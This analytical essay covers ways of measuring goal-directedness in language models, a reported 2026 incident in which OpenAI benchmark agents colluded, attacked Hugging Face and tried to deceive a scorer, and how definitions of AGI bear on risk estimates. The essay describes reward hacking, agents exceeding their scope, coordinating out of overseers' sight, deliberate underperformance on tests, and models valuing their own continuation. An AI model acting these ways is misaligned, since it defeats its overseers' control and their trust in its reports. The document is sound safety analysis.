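Here n is the number of possible actions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. p(action) is the probability of an action, assuming the system has the goal. It is proportional to e^(β × U), where U is how well the action serves the goal and β is how reliably the system picks the better action. The researcher uses the β that best predicts the system's behavior, so a system that often picks worse actions can still count as pursuing a goal.

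In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which makes the predicted probability of that move 80 per cent too. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

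| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as unlikely to be acting by chance as one that always finds it.

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much assuming a goal helps to predict what a system does. A clockwork mouse that always turns left scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, however predictable it is, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't improve the prediction. The same mouse gets the maximum score if the researcher assumes that its goal is to be on the left. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed if its own actions count as the goal, so they conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes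 wouldn't be very informative. A low score can also mean that researchers haven't thought of the right goal.

This gives some support to the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), but the choice of goal isn't completely up to the observer. A researcher can test proposed goals by changing the situation and checking which ones still predict what the system does.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that makes an agenda harder to recognise. Suppose a company's purchasing agent can influence next year's profits only through the contracts it signs this year. The agent will then look at least as goal-directed towards the contracts as towards the profits. In such cases, behaviour can't show whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

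The score also doesn't depend on where a goal came from. A hungry mouse and a mouse trained to fetch cheese can get the same score. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for agency. An agent's actions must follow from its own beliefs and desires, and an observer must be able to trace the actions back to them. They add that acting on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because the action conforms to the other person's wishes. By this standard, a high score alone would not show that a model has goals of its own.

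### Preferences that grow more consistent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them choose one from each. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, the researchers also asked each question with the options reversed and combined the answers.

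They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. The utilities vary randomly around an average, so the model need not choose the same way every time:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

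The utilities matched larger models' choices more closely. One test was how often a model's choices formed a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

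Two other experiments bear more directly on goals. The first used 20 small scenarios in which some situations were more likely than others to lead to a good outcome. Larger models valued the situations more closely in line with the outcomes they were likely to lead to, as one would expect if the models treated the situations as means to an end. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. In the second experiment, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

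Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in language models. Some of the values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

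The consistency is evidence against the idea that models just repeat scattered opinions from their training text, but a model can rank outcomes consistently without having the goal of bringing any of them about. In the fire experiment no painting was in danger, so the model only had to give another answer that matched its earlier ones. A simulated character can also have consistent tastes. Different models' preferences become more alike as the models grow, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models' training data overlap.

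They also found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, and that the predictions were better for larger models. This shows that the model contains information about which outcomes it will favour, but not that it uses this information to plan.

### Answers that change with the question

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that human and machine judgements can vary with a question's wording and context, so they combined answers from both orders of the options. As a result, a model that always picks option A looks indifferent between the outcomes, even though it is responding to the format. Larger models gave more consistent answers across variations of the same comparison, so the format probably matters less for them.

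A more serious inconsistency is that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, even though its forced choices suggest that it does. Mazeika and colleagues treat the forced choices as the model's real values and the denial as superficial. But the model may also have learned two ways of answering, one for questions about equality and one for choosing between A and B, with neither more truly its own. To tell which interpretation is right, researchers would have to see what the model does when lives are at stake in a task and nobody has asked about its preferences.

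### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied actions instead of opinions. Their question was how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the necessary skill or because it doesn't make full use of a skill it has, and a normal test score can't distinguish the two. They therefore define goal-directedness as:

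(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose random choices would give an average tower of 15 centimetres, and the model's towers average 16.5. The researchers separately test how accurately the model can measure a block, and a simulation shows that this accuracy should be enough for an average of 17. The model's goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its accuracy allows, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the accuracy it has.

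Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Some tasks asked the models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random errors in their moves and irrelevant Wikipedia passages as distractions. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

The most common failure was to measure too little. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

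The models' ranking was similar from task to task, and roughly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. However, the experiment tested only goals that the prompt assigned. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given models other aims, such as finishing quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A model that seems weakly committed to the assigned goal could therefore be more committed to another one.

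These models are also old. The researchers had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Companies have since trained their models extensively on long tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how persistent a model is in 2026.

### Consistent errors and random ones

If a model had a goal that conflicted with its instructions, one would expect its errors to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by dividing errors into two parts:

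error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. If a model alternates between 104 and 112, its average is 108, so the squared bias is 64 and the variance is 16. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total squared error "error-incoherence". In this case it is 16/80, or 20 per cent.

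The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times. The tests included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. On one question about disconnecting the model, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

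The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

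Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their result is useful but limited evidence about goals, for two reasons. First, random errors can come from ignorance rather than the absence of a goal. A quiz contestant who guesses differently each time on a hard question still wants to win. Second, error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 15, incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent.

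Hägele and colleagues identify a more important exception. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training rewards matched what people wanted. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve.

These results conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale, but much less than they first appear to. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two outcomes, which is a short task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models become more consistent on easy questions. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers before calculating utilities, and Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts removes much of the randomness. A model can therefore have stable preferences on average and still fail to act on them consistently over a long task.

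### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents acted together for several days, against the intentions of the people running them. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many found a way to communicate and went on to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

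OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

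The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

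METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flags. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the specified weakness. Much of their later effort went into trying to deceive or interfere with this check. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

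The companies' accounts differ in emphasis. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's August account still gives looking up solutions as a main reason for the attack. But OpenAI also says that many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. METR's explanation accounts for this better, since an agent that only wanted the answers would have no reason to continue after getting them. It is a good example of the intentional stance because it explains otherwise baffling behaviour by attributing a goal and a false belief to the agents.

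METR's evidence has gaps. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised these terms and called for investigators to have full editorial independence.

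### Three explanations of what the agents wanted

One explanation is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too far. OpenAI had told them to solve difficult problems, some of which had no solution, and they rarely gave up. The main participants were agents that used a great deal of reasoning. Some recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task but went ahead to get a solution. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

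This explains why the agents persisted, but not what they were pursuing. The task was to break into a particular program through a particular weakness. An agent that cared only about doing this would have had no use for a false record of success. The agents were trying to get a passing score, though OpenAI had assigned the task to measure their ability.

The second explanation, that the agents had learned this goal in training, fits better. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack. It found that complex cheating had become more common during the run, and that training had then reinforced it. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package obtained the original and submitted a copy, which earned it a high reward. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during training. OpenAI's timeline dates the first such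 message to 12 May, almost two months before the attack.

OpenAI reasonably says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took some part in the attack, so the cause may not be confined to one model. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and give it the same impossible tasks. Still, the same tendency appeared in different kinds of task before the incident, as one would expect of a learned goal.

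The attack also looks like the exception that Hägele and colleagues described. The agents reasoned for a very long time, yet hundreds of them kept working towards the same wrong end. Imperfect rewards may have given the agents a consistent bias, and sharing results may have helped them correct each other's random errors, much as averaging does.

The third explanation is that the agents had their own agenda. The best evidence is that some of them stopped working on their own tasks. They collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group, and one noted that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others took part in experiments that put their own scores at risk. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would have had little reason to take part, unless it expected to benefit from what the group learned.

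However, METR traces the large joint projects back to the scorer. Agents with impossible tasks needed a general way to pass, and the group was more likely to find one than any single agent. Access and credentials help with this, as with almost any goal, so instrumental convergence can explain why agents collected them. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem is a reason not to infer a desire for power from the collecting alone.

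The group also did not behave like a unified agent. Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to stop. One hesitated because its instructions did not cover harming outside systems, and another told it to proceed and gave it six minutes. A different agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident. A goal that one agent adopts from another did not come from a developer or a user, but calling it the agent's own would be misleading.

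Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This was outside the scope of METR's investigation, so METR's finding about motive doesn't cover it. If the agents kept gathering access after it could no longer affect any score, that would be much better evidence that they had goals of their own than anything METR describes.

### Evidence for each kind of goal

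There is strong evidence that models can pursue a goal for the length of a single task. Models from early 2025 did so only weakly, while some agents from July 2026 continued for days despite repeated failures.

Assigned goals that persist across tasks are harder to judge, because none of these experiments follows a model from one task to the next. The attack shows that an agent can put its current task ahead of a standing restriction, even when it recognises the restriction. It also shows how a goal might outlast a task, either because training builds it into the parameters that every new agent shares or because agents leave notes for later ones. After OpenAI's repairs wiped an earlier message board, agents created another on the day testing resumed.

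The best-supported candidate for an agenda of the models' own is the desire to pass whatever test they are taking. Nobody assigned it, and it recurs in different tasks. But it may arise separately in each test, with no plan connecting them. A full agenda would also have to influence what a model does when there is no test to pass, and neither the experiments nor METR's investigation shows this.

Good behaviour doesn't rule out a model having goals of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong internal objectives may still appear helpful and obedient, because doing so serves those objectives. Good behaviour reveals less about a model's goals as the model becomes more capable.

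## How the definition changes the assessment of risk

Researchers can't yet establish what goals a capable model has, so people who judge its danger also look at what is easier to observe, such as what it can do and how long it works unsupervised. Definitions of AGI differ in which of these they include, and the choice affects policy. In 2024 war games, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, according to a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

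The table compares the definitions discussed so far and adds two more. The forecasting website Metaculus asks when a single software system will pass four particular tests. In the last row, AGI means a broadly capable system that also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of AI agents from computer science, and Franklin and Graesser's is the only one in which the agent pursues "its own agenda". "No" means that a definition doesn't require the property, though a system could still have it.

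| Definition | What it measures | Action | Autonomy | Unity | Own agenda | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Yes | No | No | No | Not scored |
| Drexler's AI services | Tasks that a collection of services can do | No | No | No | No | Not scored |
| Ortega's imitator | Closeness to what a teacher would do | Yes | No | No | No | Not scored |
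| Morris and colleagues | Rank among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No | No (separate scale) | No | No | Not scored |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | In a few tasks | No | No | No | Not scored |
| Chen and his co-authors | Breadth across fields, with some depth in each | No | No | No | No | Not scored, but earlier models qualified |
| ARC Prize | Efficiency at learning any human skill | Yes | Within a task | No | No | Not shown to be AGI |
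| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Yes | Yes | No | No | No formal claim |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose model) | Range of distinct tasks | No | No | No | No | Not scored |
| Metaculus (weakly general AI) | Four tests | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not scored |
| Strict agency definition | Broad capability in pursuit of its own goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not scored |

Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that OpenAI hasn't formally claimed that Astra is AGI, but Brockman personally thinks "we're there". Astra comes closer than its predecessor to the autonomy that the charter requires. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored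 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. Gary Marcus objects in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) that progress in areas such as programming doesn't establish general competence. Neither the scores nor his objection concerns Astra's goals, so someone who uses the strict agency definition could accept all of this evidence and still have no reason to call Astra AGI.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

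An explicit estimate shows how much can depend on agency. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He avoided the term AGI, which he thought people sometimes use to mean little more than "the special sauce". Instead he considered systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, engineering or persuasion.
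- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to work out what it would gain from more power, for example by preventing people from switching it off.

A system can meet these conditions without being general or unified, and without having an agenda of its own. Carlsmith allows an agentic planner to consist of many parts that don't plan, and to have objectives only while it works on a task. AlphaGo counts as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it chooses its output to advance some objective.

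Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the premises above it are true, so one can multiply them.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
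| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The dispute over agency affects the premise about incentives most directly. Carlsmith gave this premise 80 per cent, and his doubt came mainly from the possibility that agentic planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful. Collections of specialised systems might perform the same tasks, as Drexler proposed, or neural networks might perform them without planning in the relevant sense. Someone more convinced by Drexler might give the premise 20 per cent. If the other figures stay the same, the product falls to about 1.3 per cent, even though this person and Carlsmith expect AI to become equally capable.

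Today's market for agents supports a higher estimate. Setting the probability of the incentives premise to 100 per cent gives 6.4 per cent, and also setting the first premise to 100 per cent gives 9.9 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the individual premises.

All these numbers are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. A long chain of premises can also bias an estimate downwards. Six premises at 90 per cent each multiply to only 53 per cent, so someone reluctant to be very confident about any one premise will end up doubting the conclusion. Carlsmith tested this with a three-premise version, which came to about 5 per cent, as the six-premise version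 had, but by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that Carlsmith asks how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how they would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5 per cent implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen.

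More importantly, Carlsmith estimated only the risk from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He left out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, and cases where it causes a catastrophe without seeking power. The total risk from AI could therefore be higher than 1.3 per cent, even if doubts about agents justify lowering his estimate to that figure.

### Harm from systems with no agenda

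*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Misuse requires the least of the AI system, which may work exactly as its designers intended. A program that only finds weaknesses in software isn't AGI by any definition in the table, but a thief can still use it. Breadth makes misuse worse because it removes the need for accomplices. One system could choose the target, find the weakness, write the deceptive email and explain how to move the money.

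Assigned goals can also cause accidents. Suppose a clinic tells a scheduling system to minimise the average wait. Nine patients need ten minutes each and one needs two hours. The average wait is 144 minutes if the long case goes first and 45 minutes if it goes last, so the system puts it last. If new routine patients keep arriving, the patient who needs two hours never sees a doctor. Grey and Segerie call this kind of failure specification gaming and classify it as misalignment because the result conflicts with what people wanted. But the clinic chose the goal, and the system has no aim beyond it. The same mistake could do far more harm if the system managed a power grid or a country's food supply.

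*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a systemic risk that requires neither malicious users nor AI systems coordinating to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and around 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

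If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them even easier to replace. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that benefit from automation would also use their growing wealth to influence it.

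Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays workers 60, and automation then cuts labour's share to 10 per cent. If output grows to 1,000 units, workers receive 100. They are richer but have much less influence over what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. If output only triples, they receive 30 and may struggle to pay for land and energy that AI companies also want. In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs. Income from shares or government payments could make up for the lost wages, but only if someone arranges for workers to receive it.

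*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Kasirzadeh, in which less severe harms accumulate. Both accounts assume that AI improves without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption does need a defence, since unemployed people buy less and an economy in crisis has less to spend on data centres.

If AI systems pursue only the goals their owners assign, the owners would seem to gain whatever power workers lose. That would be bad for most people, but it wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition limits the owners too, because anyone who resists handing decisions to AI will lose to someone who doesn't. This is plausible for a company with many rivals, but less so for a government or a monopoly. Broad capability and ordinary commercial incentives are therefore enough for most people to lose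 influence to a few. For everyone to lose influence, there would also have to be strong competition, or AI systems that keep pursuing their goals after their owners lose control of them.

### Why some people treat agency as the danger

Carlsmith had a good reason to concentrate on agents, because a system that seeks power may work against the people who want to stop it. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. A harmful system that doesn't seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and Carlsmith found it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may notice and still be unable to coordinate, though a problem that doesn't resist is still easier to fix.

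Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, includes a form of agency in his definition of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads the abbreviation as "autonomous general intelligence" and applies it to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at predicting protein structures but has little generality or autonomy. Early chatbots had generality and some intelligence but could do little without supervision. Aguirre thinks people can control and benefit from systems with one or two of these properties. He thinks a system with all three would be much harder to control and could replace people outright, because this combination is what makes people hard to replace.

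His policy proposals follow from this. Rules would be stricter for systems with more of the three properties, developers of systems with all three would be liable for harm even without negligence, and limits on computing power would keep anyone from building the most powerful ones. In the terms used here, however, Aguirre's AGI must have autonomy but doesn't need an agenda of its own, so a system that ran a company for years on its owner's instructions would qualify.

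The main difficulty is deciding how much autonomy counts as high. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without grades of autonomy, regulators may apply the same rules to very different agents and create needless barriers or dangerous gaps. A system's autonomy also depends on its harness, so a customer can move a general, intelligent model into Aguirre's overlap by connecting it to a bank account and letting it run overnight. A rule based on the overlap would have to cover how people use a model as well as how developers train it.

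Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants to design AI without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Suppose a patient's illness has two possible explanations, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. A drug works 90 per cent of the time if the first is right and 20 per cent if the second is. The system would give the drug a 69 per cent chance of working (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). Its training would reward accurate probabilities and give it no reason to prefer one outcome for the patient over another.

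A language model trained to imitate people can reproduce their aims and deceptions along with their knowledge. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence such as "the drug is safe" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and then assess the possible reasons for writing it.

One objection is that anyone could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could ask it which of a hundred possible actions would most probably raise a company's profits, carry out the best one, report the result and ask again. The combination would pursue a goal even though Scientist AI would still only answer questions. Under Carlsmith's definition, the combination would be an agentic planner, since the parts don't have to plan individually. If the answers were good enough, the combination would also have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

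Bengio and his co-authors accept that people may build agents despite the risks, and they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the software would block any action above a set limit. Scientist AI has no stake in the agent's success, so it should have no motive to help the agent hide something.

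This is a good reply for a developer who wants the guardrail, though the limit would have to be very strict. If it allowed actions with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, an agent that took 100,000 actions at that limit, with independent risks, would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. The reply is much weaker against someone who has a copy of Scientist AI and leaves the guardrail out. Stopping that person takes security and law. Even then, the design could make the resulting agent less likely to have a goal that training produced by accident, because a person would have chosen its goal.

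### How definitions move forecasts

Risk also depends on how much time people have to prepare, and forecasts of AGI differ by decades partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* sets tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. They include a moderately difficult Turing test, questions about ambiguous sentences, the mathematics section of a university entrance exam and an old video game. Metaculus also has a stricter question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on a prediction market, describes the tasks as ones that at least some humans can complete. They include a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send the system pictures and sound and try to expose it as a machine. A robot must also assemble a complicated model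 car.

Both questions require "a single unified software system". According to the explanation that Andy Matuschak reproduces in his notes, "unified" means integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a question or report on its progress in a practical task. This stops somebody from winning with separate programs for each test, and it would exclude many collections like Drexler's. But it is a weaker requirement than being a unified agent, because a system can describe its own work without having one consistent set of goals. (Matuschak himself already regards GPT-4 as a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI".)

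Professional surveys use other definitions. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026.

| What has to happen | Source | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four easier tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| One system passes the harder tests, including robotics | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
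| AI beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2116 |

The forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are more than four years apart, although many of the same people probably answered both. Differences between the surveys are harder to interpret because different people answered them. Machines that do *every* task should arrive later than AI that does only non-physical work, but the table lists them three years earlier.

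The wording of a question can matter as much as its content. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey in which researchers gave a median chance of either more than 30 or more than 50 per cent that machines would do every task by 2066, depending on how the question was put. For full automation of labour by the same year, they gave 3 or 10 per cent. It is hard to see why that should be so much less likely, since a job consists of tasks. Even Sarma and colleagues, who warn about inconsistent definitions, describe "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as beating humans at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person. (Language models drafted most of their report, and people checked it.)

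A definition also affects how a forecast responds to news. In August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028, although models had become much more capable. Forecasters may have doubted that anyone would bother to run those particular tests on one system. The median on the stricter question hardly changed. It was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March, and October 2032 in July. All these forecasts predate the release of Astra.

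Sarma and colleagues suggest separating three events: the first appearance of a capability, its widespread use, and its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could then both be right. Which event matters most depends on the risk. A model that can help make a weapon is dangerous as soon as somebody can steal it, while gradual disempowerment requires widespread use.

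### Capability thresholds in place of AGI

AI developers have largely avoided defining AGI in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels all start from particular harms, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer describes an ability that would make the harm much more likely, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. The main reason for this approach, given by Sarma and colleagues, is that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition.

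For example, nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI before OpenAI restricted it, and the decision would have been the same if ARC Prize had called the model AGI. OpenAI says Astra is its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Business Standard explains as the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems, largely without help. In testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. OpenAI therefore restricted the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users.

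Some thresholds concern autonomy as well as knowledge, but they too measure what a model *can* do. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, since rewritten, included a threshold for the ability to do AI research without supervision, because such a model could speed up the development of its successors. Google DeepMind's framework has levels for the reasoning a model would need to evade human oversight.

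Such thresholds work best for a model that falls below them. If it can't break into a well-defended network, it doesn't much matter whether it would try. Once a model has the ability, its propensities matter a great deal, and a capability test provides almost no information about them. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one never attacks anything unless told to, while the other attacks something without being told to in one job out of 10,000. They would receive the same rating, but over a million jobs the second would make about a hundred unrequested attacks. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and more if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. A model could also do badly on a hacking test on purpose, and so appear to be below the threshold.

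Recent events suggest that developers need to test both capability and propensity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had the skill to do so, but OpenAI was surprised that they used it outside their assigned task. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No cybersecurity threshold would have revealed this problem, because it concerns the model's propensity rather than its capability.

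Testing both abilities and propensities would still miss gradual disempowerment, since developers test one model at a time. A thousand companies could each replace their staff with a model that is below every threshold and does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how much influence people keep over the economy, culture and government, as well as test the models.
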